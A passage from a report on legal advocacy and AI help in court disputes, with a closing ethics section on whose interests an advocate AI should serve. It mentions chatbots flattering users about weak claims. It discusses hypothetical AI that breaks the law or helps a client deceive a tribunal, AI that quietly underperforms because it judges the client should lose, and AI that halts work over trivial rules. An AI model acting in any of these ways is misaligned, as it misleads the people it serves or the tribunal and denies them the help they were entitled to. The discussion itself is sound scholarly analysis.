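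In *A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court*, Eagly and Shafer (2015) analysed 1.2 million American deportation cases. After adjusting for recorded differences, they found that immigrants with lawyers had about fifteen times the odds of applying for permission to stay, and five and a half times the odds of getting it, than those without. The study was not randomised, and the records cannot capture everything that affects whether a lawyer accepts a case or a family can pay for one, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, lawyers plausibly increase applications by telling immigrants that they can apply.

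### Where advocates change results

The table covers the randomised trials whose conditions are clearest. The Memphis figures measure the effect of having a lawyer, and the others measure the effect of being offered one.

| Setting | The other side | Conditions | What the advocate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston unemployment appeals | Former employer | Judge questions the witnesses | No detectable gain in wins |
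| Massachusetts Housing Court | Landlord, about 60% with a lawyer | Court mediators press for settlement | Nothing detectable beyond limited help |
| Massachusetts District Court | Landlord, 90% with a lawyer | Many defences, assertive tenants' lawyers | 28 points fewer homes lost |
| Memphis, rent fund open | Landlord, usually with a lawyer | Few defences, but money to offer | 37 points fewer judgments |
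| Memphis, rent fund closed | Landlord, usually with a lawyer | Few defences, no money | 8 points fewer judgments, possibly none |
| "Zenith" juvenile court | The state | More formal procedure | 16 points fewer delinquency findings |
| "Gotham" juvenile court | The state | Informal, judge-dominated | No discernible difference |

Complicated procedure seems to make advocates more valuable. Selbin and colleagues cite a review by the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur that found lawyers made more difference where procedure was more complex, although most of the studies it covered were not randomised. The District Court fits this pattern, because a tenant there could gain a lot from motions and jury demands if she knew how to use them.

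An active judge can make a lawyer less useful for opposite reasons. In Boston, the judge asked the questions a lawyer would have asked, and people who weren't offered a lawyer usually won. In Gotham, the judges discouraged lawyers from doing their job. A trial that only compares people with and without lawyers would find lawyers less useful in both courts, but wouldn't show why. To learn why, someone has to check whether unrepresented people are getting what the law entitles them to. Nobody checked this in the Massachusetts Housing Court, where two-thirds of both groups lost their homes.

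The value of an advocate depends less consistently on whether the opponent has one. Landlords had lawyers more often in the District Court than in the Housing Court, which fits the larger effect of tenants' lawyers in the District Court. But in Memphis, landlords usually had lawyers both before and after the rent fund closed, and tenants' lawyers still helped far less after it closed.

The evidence on local knowledge is also mixed. In Memphis, two specialists handled many of the cases, and 14 briefly trained lawyers from other fields handled the rest. The specialists obtained more postponements, but their clients were not significantly less likely to end up with a judgment. The programme assigned lawyers mostly by availability, so this comparison is reasonable but not randomised. On the landlords' side, *Professional Landlord Attorneys Result in Higher Costs for Tenants and More Evictions*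 (Pish, 2026) describes a study of 2,373 lawyers in Massachusetts. Those who handled many evictions finished cases faster than occasional practitioners and won more money and more evictions. They also worked more often for corporate landlords, who may bring stronger cases, so their experience may explain only part of the difference.

The explanation that best fits all of these results is that an advocate changes the outcome when the person has a defence, a right or a source of money that the court will not bring up unprompted. In Memphis after 2022, many tenants owed the rent and had no defence, and good lawyers could only get them more time.

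### Can information replace an advocate?

Information is much cheaper than a lawyer, and the District Court trial is a good test of whether information is enough. Every tenant in it attended the class and had help with the forms. As a result, 74% of the tenants who were not offered a lawyer demanded a jury trial, nearly the same share as among those who were. Yet 62% of the tenants who were not offered a lawyer lost their homes, against 34% of those who were. Greiner and colleagues suggest that a jury demand puts more pressure on a landlord when it comes from a lawyer who might take the case to a jury.

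Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. A non-randomised study in one California court found that tenants who had help only with drafting their reply to an eviction suit did no better in the end. In an Arizona trial, online self-help material left tenants worse off. That result undermines the assumption that free information can do no harm, although one website is too little evidence to condemn self-help in general. In Houston, researchers texted legal information to people at risk of eviction. Proof Over Precedent's *Can Texts Help Secure Housing and Avoid Evictions?* (2025) presents that project as a pilot that justifies a full trial, so the project does not settle the question.

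The best case for offering information instead of representation comes from Boston, where people could tell their story to a judge who asked the right questions. Someone who knows the hearing date, the documents to bring and the point in dispute may need little else there. It seems plausible that information can replace representation in simple disputes before a helpful tribunal, but not where a document works mainly as a threat.

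Short personal help may be a good compromise. If the Housing Court's lawyers for the day achieved as much as full representation, they did it in about a seventh of the lawyer time. But they negotiated in person in the corridor, which a leaflet cannot do. In *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court*, Greiner and Griffin (2026) have registered a pilot trial of limited help in Albuquerque, where three judges each hear about twenty eviction cases between 8:30 and 10:30 a.m., or about six minutes per case.

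### What an AI could take over

None of these trials tested an AI. A chatbot that reads a person's letters and drafts replies offers more help than a leaflet or a class, but less than a lawyer if it cannot attend a hearing, negotiate or call a witness. The trials are most useful for working out which parts of a lawyer's help can be provided through text alone.

An AI would probably be good at requesting more time. The Memphis lawyers' first step was a standard request that a current AI could draft in seconds, and lawyers from other fields learned to make it with little training. An AI could also tell people about applications they have never heard of, and help of this kind may account for part of the effect in the immigration study. For a disability claim, it could list the missing medical evidence before the first decision, though the claimant would still have to get it from her doctors.

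An AI could guide a tenant through an application to the rent fund in Memphis, which meant collecting a lease and a record of the debt, often with the landlord's cooperation. It would be less good at negotiating with the landlord afterwards, because a landlord may drop a case when a lawyer calls with a promise of payment but might ignore the same offer in a letter from the tenant.

The District Court result is probably the hardest for an AI to reproduce. The tenants without a lawyer already had competent paperwork, which is what an AI provides, and the lawyers' advantage appeared after the paperwork was done. If the Philadelphia defenders did better because their investigators found witnesses, an AI could not reproduce much of their advantage either. An AI could learn a particular judge's habits from published decisions, but many eviction courts and tribunals publish few, and it is unclear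 whether this knowledge changes results even for human lawyers.

Offering people AI help will also have a smaller effect than using it has, because not everyone will take up the offer. In the Housing Court trial, about 44% of the control group whose cases reached court never used the free lawyer for the day. Most of those had no other lawyer either, even though they had contacted legal aid and attended a class or meeting. If an AI raised its users' chances of success by ten percentage points, but only one person in five used it, offering it to everyone would raise the overall success rate by two points. The people who didn't use it might well be those who most needed help.

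Supplying an advocate to everyone can also change how the other side behaves, which a small trial cannot detect. New York City introduced its right to a lawyer in eviction cases district by district. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) used this non-random rollout and found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years. A benefits department could similarly respond to a million well-drafted appeals by changing its forms, deadlines or own use of AI.

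The claimant with the £4,000 notice is closer to the Boston claimants than to a tenant in the District Court, because the panel is supposed to ask its own questions and she does not have to bargain with a landlord's lawyer. If the dispute is about wages and dates, good written help may give her most of what a representative would. But if it depends on whether the panel believes her account of who lived in her home, she will have to answer the questions herself, although her AI can rehearse them with her beforehand.

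## What AI advocates have done for people so far

Researchers could measure what a human lawyer adds because they assigned free help by lottery. Chatbots reached every internet user at about the same time, without a lottery. The evidence on AI advocates therefore comes from court records, where researchers look for changes after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and from experiments in which AI models argue before AI judges.

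### More people are suing without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented litigant stayed near 11% for about two decades, then rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases grew from an average of 23,210 a year before the 2023 fiscal year to 41,490 in 2025. Plaintiffs account for the increase, since the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Lawyers filed about as many cases as before.

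The rise in self-representation is concentrated in cases where most of the work is drafting. Shah and Levy split case types into two halves by how often people handled them without a lawyer before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in the half where this was already common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in the other half, which includes patents and insurance.

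They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, taking 200 from each year. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of these complaints, and the archive underrepresents people who represent themselves, so 18% is not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI.

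In a study of four state courts, the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara County, California, that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. That share excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that among the county's self-represented litigants, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, and that about a third of lawyers' complaints also showed such signs.

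These percentages depend heavily on the method. The Stanford researchers found that a detector could flag from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found invented citations, where AI was almost certainly involved. They then estimated how many new complaints were more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. This approach is sensible, but people who file invented citations are probably among the least careful users, so it may miss someone who rewrites the AI's draft in her own words.

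### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy say they cannot prove that AI caused the rise in self-represented filings, because no group went without access to AI for comparison. They argue only that the rise is hard to explain if AI played no part. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest count in any year before AI, so a local change in one court or legal aid office cannot be the reason.

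Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the original paper's claims go further than its data allow. Filings began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt and missed payments were rising. Self-represented filings had also risen by 42% between 2008 and 2012, the years around the financial crisis. In 2025, federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf pulled back, which left more people to sue for themselves. The response also argues that AI detectors are unreliable, because they tend to flag non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text.

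The data cannot settle the cause, as the response says, but the other explanations it offers fit the pattern less well than AI does. If debt were driving the rise, self-represented defendants would probably have become more common, because people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued. They became slightly less common. The retreat of federal agencies may account for part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already reached 14.5% in the year to September 2024. The detector wrongly flagged one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal prose for AI text but doesn't show how much AI text it misses. AI probably explains a good part of the rise, but nobody can say how much.

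### What happened to the cases

Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, before and after AI. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Shah and Levy conclude that outcomes have hardly changed, while Georgetown Law suggests that the extra settlements and fewer losses may be an improvement. The number of cases also roughly doubled, so settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. More people are therefore getting something, though a settlement can be worth very little.

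The cases also involve more paperwork. Self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. A docket is the court's list of everything that happens in a case, so these entries include judges' orders as well as the parties' filings. The cases took about as long as before. This looks much like the contest in which both sides use more advocacy and win as often as before.

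In *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson tried to identify complaints that people had drafted with AI by scoring each one on three features: even sentence lengths, words that AI overuses, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so the useful number is the increase in the share of complaints flagged. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court form, that share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

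The study then compared finished cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs, 406 with flagged complaints and 1,911 with unflagged ones. These were civil rights cases and cases in a broad category called "other statutory".

| How the case ended | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed it | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

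The gap in dismissals is probably not due to chance, since a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 13 percentage points. The win rates are far less informative because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, and the plaintiffs won three of them. *The New Pro Se* therefore does not claim that AI drafting lowers the chance of winning.

Part of the dismissal gap may come from when the cases were filed. AI use kept rising, so flagged complaints tend to be newer. A case filed in 2025 appears among the finished cases only if it ended quickly, and many cases that end quickly are dismissed. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by following every case for the same number of days.

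### Weaker cases or weaker help?

The dismissal rate can rise even if AI harms no one's case, because easier filing may bring in people with weaker claims who would not otherwise have filed. Economists and statisticians call this selection, and it can hide a real benefit.

Suppose 1,000 people sue and 200 of them, or 20%, settle. AI then raises their chance of settling to 22%, or 220 settlements, and brings in 500 new people with weaker cases, of whom 10%, or 50, settle. There are now 70 more settlements, but the overall rate has fallen to 18%. For the same reason, the stable outcomes in Shah and Levy could mean either that AI made no difference or that better drafting offset weaker cases.

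Selection can also do harm. In this example, 450 of the newcomers get nothing, and each may have lost months of effort and a $405 federal filing fee. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots worsen this by agreeing too readily with their users, which makes weak claims look stronger than they are. Some people value putting a claim before a judge even if it is dismissed, but a person whose claim was dismissed might still have preferred an honest warning.

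It is only partly clear who the new filers are. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared before in the study's sample, compared with 70% of the others, so habitual litigants did not file most of them. There is little sign that AI is mostly reaching the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who cannot afford the fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Chatbot users in the British survey were also more often employed.

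The flagged group may also not represent everyone who uses AI. The measure detects visible AI prose, so it probably catches people who paste in a draft unchanged more often than people who use AI to research the law and then write for themselves. If careful users mostly go undetected, their better results count towards the unflagged group.

### Suits against the government

Very little of this evidence separates disputes with the state from other disputes. Court statistics sort cases by subject, and the defendant in a civil rights suit may be a city, a police officer or a private company. The federal database records whether the United States is a party, but neither study reports outcomes separately for those cases. The Stanford figures do not separate public from private defendants either. So nobody can tell from these data whether people with AI do better or worse against a public body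 than against a company.

*The New Pro Se* does show how the share of self-represented plaintiffs changed in each subject after ChatGPT.

| Subject | Usual opponent | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Other statutory | Mixed | +8.3 |
| Civil rights | Mixed, often a public body | +7.4 |
| Torts (mostly injury claims) | Mostly private | +5.2 |
| Tax | Federal government | +4.7 |
| Contract | Mostly private | +3.3 |
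| Social Security | Federal government | −2.3 |
| Immigration | Federal government | −3.7 |

Shah and Levy suggest that the largest increases are in civil rights, immigration and benefit appeals, and that federal agencies may end up with a backlog of lawsuits they can't clear. The table supports them on civil rights but not on the other two. They divide case types into two halves, and Social Security appeals and most immigration suits are in the half where the self-represented share hardly changed. The number of self-represented cases could still have grown while their share fell, if cases brought by lawyers grew faster.

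The difference may come from the work each case requires. In a civil rights complaint, the plaintiff describes what happened to her, and a chatbot can help almost anyone do that. A plaintiff in a Social Security suit must find a legal error in a record the agency has already compiled, so a chatbot needs the whole record to be much use. The British claimant with the £4,000 notice is in between, because her tribunal looks at the facts afresh but the department holds most of the records.

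Some people have used AI to help them sue the government in Vermont's federal court. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all the additional filers had applied for immigration benefits such as a green card and wanted a judge to order the immigration service to decide their delayed applications. Applicants shared instructions online. Shah and Levy reproduce a Reddit guide whose writer drafted the claim with Microsoft's Copilot and paid a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

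These claims suit an AI unusually well. The applicant knows when she applied, the agency can hardly dispute that it hasn't answered, and she is asking only for a decision, favorable or not. She doesn't need to see the agency's files. Shah and Levy do not report how the Vermont cases ended, so even for these claims the evidence shows only that AI got people to court.

### The missing trial

A randomised trial would avoid the selection problem, but no such trial of AI help for claimants or tenants appears to have reported results by early December 2026. An earlier piece by the Georgetown response's author argued that there is little evidence that any legal technology helps people.

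Such a trial would have to be large. If tenants avoid eviction in half of all cases and an AI raises that by five percentage points, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is more than the whole Memphis eviction trial had. If only one person in five used the AI on offer, each group would need about 39,000.

The control group would also have free chatbots on their phones. The Boston trial had a similar difficulty, because many people who were not offered a lawyer found one anyway. A realistic trial would therefore compare a specialised tool with whatever people already use. It would measure how much better the tool is than ordinary AI, but could not show how much AI helps compared with no help at all.

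The closest thing to a controlled result comes from the Los Angeles Superior Court, which is working with Stanford researchers on AI that helps the court review documents in debt cases. In preliminary evaluations, reviewers with AI made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than reviewers without it, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). Even without AI of their own, people sued by debt collectors could benefit from this if the court notices that the collector's documents don't prove the debt.

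### Unequal advocates before an AI judge

In a laboratory experiment, Suttle and Lillis gave strong and weak advocates the same 15 divided appeals. The advocates were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its newer GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which together wrote 1,200 arguments. The judges were 20 models or versions of models with different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the party that should win.

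Because chance decided the sides and the order of the arguments, each advocate would win about half its trials if the arguments made no difference. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure how persuadable a judge is by how far the results depart from half. For two advocates that win w₁ and w₂ of n trials, the measure is

|w₁ − w₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the result is 0.25, the stronger advocate's win rate minus one half.

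Every judge was persuadable to some extent. The table converts the results back into win rates for the stronger advocate. "Closed" models can be used only on their developers' terms, while anyone can download an "open" one.

| Judges | Average over all pairs of advocates | Most unequal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Large closed models | 60–63% | 66–79% |
| Large open models | 64–70% | 75–91% |
| All 20 set-ups | 58–71% | 63–91% |

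The gap between closed and open judges could matter in practice because Suttle and Lillis expect public users to prefer open models, for reasons such as security. In this experiment, a better advocate had more influence over the large open models. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

A poor judge can also get a low score. One that decides at random, or always favours whoever comes first, would score zero, just like one that reasons carefully and independently. For the most unequal pair, GPT-5-nano, a small model, scored lowest on its minimal reasoning setting. After further tests, Suttle and Lillis concluded that some of the models that seemed hard to persuade may have failed to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

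The experiment also tested whether the stronger advocates won through better legal points or better writing. In one version, the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question. In the other, they also saw a summary of the arguments top lawyers had made in the real appeal. This summary should help weak advocates catch up if they lose mainly because they miss good points, but make little difference if they lose because of how they present their points.

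The summary made little difference to the largest gaps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and more time to think, the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair won 73% of trials in one version and 75% in the other. With DeepSeek's chat model as the judge, that advocate won about 90% in both. This suggests finding the right points is only a small part of the advantage. The rest may include better legal reasoning in support of the same points, as well as rhetoric.

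The contest formula can be used to estimate roughly how much these gaps could lower a claimant's chance of winning. If an advocate wins 75% of the time in evenly balanced cases, its odds are 3 to 1, so facing it divides the claimant's odds by three. A claimant who would win 70% of the time with equally good advocates on both sides would then win 44% of the time. Her chance would fall only to about 58% with the judge that the arguments swayed least, but to about 21% with the judges they swayed most.

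The danger is probably smaller in an ordinary benefit dispute than in the experiment, which used divided appeals, where persuasion can most affect the outcome. If a payslip settles the question, a competent AI judge should reach the same answer whoever argues the case.

An AI judge may also respond to different arguments than a human judge would. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The study varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction. Sympathy influenced the human judges despite being legally irrelevant, and they tended to discount the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not influenced by sympathy, as was the case with law students in a similar experiment.

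An AI judge like that would be swayed by the right precedent but might not be by a moving account of hardship. This could help a claimant whom a human judge would dislike. It would be harmful only if the AI ignored hardship where the law makes it relevant, such as when a rule lets an agency waive an overpayment because recovering it would be unfair.

### Would the weaker side notice?

A claimant with only one case would find it hard to tell that her AI was worse than the state's. Suppose its weakness reduces her chance of winning from 50% to 40%. If she loses, she can't know whether she would have won with a better system. Someone would need to follow about 190 similar cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. A government department fights many similar cases and can plan across them, so it could collect those results within weeks and change its model.

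She could try to judge the advice itself, but few people seem to do so. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 accounts that people had posted on Reddit about using AI for a real legal problem. Most accounts mention no checking. A minority of users compared the answers of several models, and some asked other Reddit users before they acted. The researchers conclude that people mostly trusted the advice because it sounded like a lawyer and reassured them.

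People who post on Reddit are not typical, and someone may check an answer without mentioning it. Still, the result fits how hard it is to check an answer. Comparing two chatbots can reveal a contradiction between them, but not a defence that both overlook. A user is most likely to spot an error about her own life, such as a wrong date, and least likely to spot a missing legal argument, which is what she needed help with.

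### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist, and these errors often come to light in front of a judge. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported an early count of 712 court decisions worldwide about invented material, around 90% of them from 2025. The count comes from a database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. It includes only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, so the true number of filings with such errors must be higher.

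Stanford HAI notes that lawyers, prosecutors and judges have made the same mistake. A solicitor is accountable for bad advice, but as Owens and colleagues point out, people who use a chatbot bear the risk themselves, even though they are the least able to assess it.

Courts have shown some understanding toward people without lawyers who file material invented by AI. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York state judges issued warnings or sanctions over such material in at least 13 cases in about a year. Six of the cases involved self-represented litigants, and none of those litigants received a large fine. But even without a fine, a litigant can lose the judge's trust or the argument that depended on the invented case.

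More citations mean more chances of a false one. The AI-flagged complaints in *The New Pro Se* had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would have 30 citations instead of 22. If, for illustration, each citation had a 1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false citation would be 26% instead of 20%. Newer models with access to legal databases should make fewer such errors, but a long filing is safe only if the error rate is very low.

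Software can catch some of these mistakes. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes several kinds of error. A database lookup can show that a case doesn't exist, or that a reference leads to a different case from the one named. Somebody has to open the judgment to find a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a real case that doesn't support the argument. The last of these is the hardest for a layperson, who may read the whole judgment without seeing the problem. Dan Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, told reporters he worries that an AI can craft an argument from genuine cases that a court still shouldn't rely on.

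A false citation could do the claimant with the £4,000 notice more harm than losing the legal point it was meant to support. If her appeal depends on who lived in her home, she needs the panel members to believe her, and a made-up tribunal decision in her papers gives them a reason to doubt her. She can avoid most of the risk by leaving out any case she hasn't opened and read. In a dispute about wages and dates, she may not need to cite a case.

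## Whose interests an advocate AI should serve

A made-up ruling hurts both the claimant and the tribunal, so nobody would want her AI to cite one. In other cases their interests conflict, and her AI has to favour one of them. An AI's principal is the person or body it acts for and takes instructions from. Suppose the £4,000 notice is entirely mistaken, and four things happen during the several weeks the claimant works on her appeal with an AI.

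- She mentions that for two years she earned £150 a month in cash from cleaning and never declared it. The notice has nothing to do with this money, and the department doesn't know about it.
- The AI finds a ruling against her on a legal point in her appeal. The department has not cited it.
- The AI finds an error in the department's software that must have affected thousands of people. The department then offers to cancel her debt if she drops the appeal and keeps the terms private.
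- Angry about the delay, she asks the AI to send 300 requests for records, none of which could help her.

Lawyers have argued about cases like these for two centuries, and their main answers carry over to AI surprisingly well.

### The client alone

In 1820 the British government asked Parliament to end the marriage of King George IV and strip Queen Caroline of her title. Her lawyer, Henry Brougham, told the House of Lords that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world, and that person is his client". The American law professor Monroe Freedman gave the best-known modern defence of this view in a 1966 article on criminal defence. Adapted to AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

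1. A person in a dispute with the state cannot protect her rights without help from someone who understands the law.
2. Nobody can help her properly without knowing all the facts, including the embarrassing ones.
3. She will reveal those facts only if she trusts her helper not to use them against her.
4. The state has its own representative and a neutral tribunal decides, so her helper need not look after anyone else.
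5. Her AI should therefore serve her alone.

A lawyer is supposed to learn everything the client knows, keep it secret and be candid with the court. Freedman saw that the lawyer can't do all three if the client insists on lying in the witness box. He would sacrifice candour. He thought the lawyer should try hard to talk the client out of lying but, if that failed, present the testimony like any other. American professional rules now mostly reject his view.

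Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want AI agents that act only for their users. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one party, from a go-between, who moves back and forth between parties. They worry that companies such as Google and Amazon will own the agents through which people shop and search, and that these agents will put the company first while knowing the user intimately. They propose agents that run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, possibly with a credential certifying a fiduciary duty to put the user's interests first.

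Their paper is about commercial platforms, but the distinction also applies to government. A chatbot on a benefits department's website is at best a go-between. It may explain a form accurately, but the claimant would be unwise to tell it about the cleaning money, and she shouldn't expect it to look for errors in the department's software.

An AI that served her alone would still warn her that bank records or a neighbour could reveal the cash, and that lying to the tribunal could turn a debt into a prosecution. But if it judged a particular lie to be safe, it could help her tell it and still be serving her alone. Kapoor and colleagues do not go that far. They want safety standards because they accept that user-controlled agents could help fraudsters and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty.

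### Does it matter that the opponent is the state?

The philosopher David Luban, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), found the usual defence of partisan lawyers weak for most private disputes. Nobody has shown that two partisans find the truth better than other methods do, and a company's lawyer who defeats an injured person on a technicality can't excuse himself by saying that the system expects it. But Luban made an exception for criminal defence and for some other contests between an individual and a powerful institution. Given what states have done when they could easily punish people, a society has good reason to make punishment difficult, and a fiercely partisan defence is one way to do that.

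William Simon, a law professor, replied in *The Ethics of Criminal Defense* (1993) that the supposedly powerful state is often a few overworked officials, and that misleading them helps people who deserve punishment as much as people the state is abusing. He would allow aggressive tactics when a particular punishment would be unjust, but not routinely. Luban answered that most defendants get far too little advocacy, so excessive zeal is rarely the problem.

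AI strengthens both sides of this exchange. Simon's picture of overworked officials fits a department less well when its AI reads every file, which supports Luban's argument. But Simon's worry about tactics becomes more serious, because lack of time used to limit how zealous an advocate could be. A legal aid lawyer with a hundred clients has no time to send 300 pointless requests for one of them, while an AI could send them in an afternoon.

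Luban's argument seems to justify an AI that takes the claimant's side and volunteers no information to the department. It is a poor justification for deceiving the tribunal, because the tribunal is the claimant's main protection against the department.

### The client within the law

Most professional rules let lawyers be partisan but also give them duties to the court. The rules protect confidentiality for the reasons Freedman gives, but they also require honesty because the tribunal depends on it. A tribunal cannot decide correctly if advocates give it false facts or hide the law from it.

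English lawyers must not mislead a court, and they must tell it about relevant law even when that law hurts their client. The American Bar Association's model rules are narrower and require a lawyer to reveal only rulings from the controlling jurisdiction that go directly against the client and that the opponent has not mentioned. In an ordinary contested hearing, neither set of rules requires a lawyer to volunteer damaging facts. So the claimant's lawyer would have to mention the ruling but could keep quiet about the cleaning money.

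But he could not write that she had no other earnings. He would advise her to declare the money, because benefit rules require her to report it. If she insisted on a false statement, an English lawyer would stop acting for her without telling the tribunal why. An American lawyer who learned that he had already presented false evidence might have to tell the court.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a similar limit for AI agents, which should be loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its principal and it expects to get away with it. They point out that human agents have never had a duty to obey unlawful instructions. The law could also assume that human agents would be held liable for their own crimes, but an AI does not fear prison, so its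 developers have to build in the restraint.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't insist that AI obey every law perfectly. They think the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law matters much more than the rest, and they would consider letting an AI take some legal risks. They think the case for requiring AI to follow the law is strongest when it exercises government power and are unsure about other uses, so their argument applies more strongly to the department's AI than to the claimant's. Still, lying to keep benefit money is ordinary fraud, which any sensible list of core laws would cover.

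One difficulty is how an AI should decide what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having it predict what a court would rule. An advocate AI that did this could still make arguments that courts had not yet accepted, because it is not a crime to make an argument that loses. It can tell the claimant that the argument will probably fail and still make it as well as possible. Dropping all such arguments could be disastrous, because claimants sometimes need to show that a settled official practice is unlawful, as Robodebt's recipients did.

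Another objection is that an AI bound by a lawyer's duties would be held to a stricter standard than the claimant herself. She mustn't lie, but as a self-represented litigant she has no professional duty to cite rulings against her, so she could leave out the ruling if she had found it herself. The best reply is that the panel may find it anyway, and she will do better if her appeal already explains why it doesn't apply. It seems reasonable to require the AI to tell her about the ruling and recommend addressing it, and to forbid it from writing that no such ruling exists. The lawyer's full duty would make more sense if AI systems ever represent people at hearings in their own right.

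A law-following AI could also be too strict about minor rules. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. If a claimant's AI stopped work until she had accounted for a £20 gift from her sister, it would be acting as another official rather than as her advocate.

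### The just outcome

Simon's own view is that lawyers should do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the particular case. An AI version needs four premises:

1. The purpose of an appeal is to reach the right decision.
2. Someone who wins when she should lose takes money or protection from other people.
3. A capable AI can often tell who ought to win.
4. An AI that can tell is partly responsible for the result it helps to bring about.

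If all of these conditions hold, her AI should help her only to the extent that she is right. Universal Credit normally falls by 55p for each extra pound of earnings, so two years of undeclared cleaning money would have led to an overpayment of about £1,980. An AI that served justice would aim for that figure, which is neither what the department demands nor what she wants, while one that served her alone would try to get her debt down to zero.

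*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) lends some support to the premise that an AI can judge a case. Caputo argues that AI models resemble judges because both extend patterns from past examples to new situations and need values to choose when several answers fit. Alignment, the work of getting AI to follow human wishes and values, therefore faces much the same problems as the theory of how judges should decide. If that is right, a model good enough to argue an appeal may also be good enough to decide it.

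But a judge hears both sides. Her AI has only her letter, her papers and her memory, and if it argued less hard because it thought she should lose, it would be ruling against her in private, with no appeal. Suppose 500 people with good cases ask such an AI for help and it wrongly thinks one in five of them should lose. Then 100 people go to the tribunal with half-hearted arguments, and the panel can't correct the AI's mistake because it doesn't know about it. The AI would do much less damage by telling her honestly that she probably owes £1,980 and leaving the decision to her, which an AI that serves its client within the law can already do.

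Simon's best reply is that procedures are not always reliable. He thinks a lawyer can leave justice to the procedure when it works well but has to take more responsibility when it doesn't. He discusses a welfare claimant whose payments are lower because she lives rent-free with a relative, and asks whether her lawyer should suggest a token rent. The answer depends partly on what the rule is for and on how basic her need is. On this view, pursuing justice does not always make an advocate less partisan. An AI could leave a lot to a careful benefits panel but should push harder for a claimant if nobody checks the department's figures.

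### Counting everyone affected

The workshop reported by O'Keefe and colleagues also discussed giving AI fiduciary duties to many people at once, perhaps including "the general public" or even "the Constitution". The reasoning is that an AI has relationships with many parties and should balance all of them. Other claimants, taxpayers and officials have no representative in the claimant's conversation with her AI. And because one model may advise a million people, how it advises them affects the public much as a policy would.

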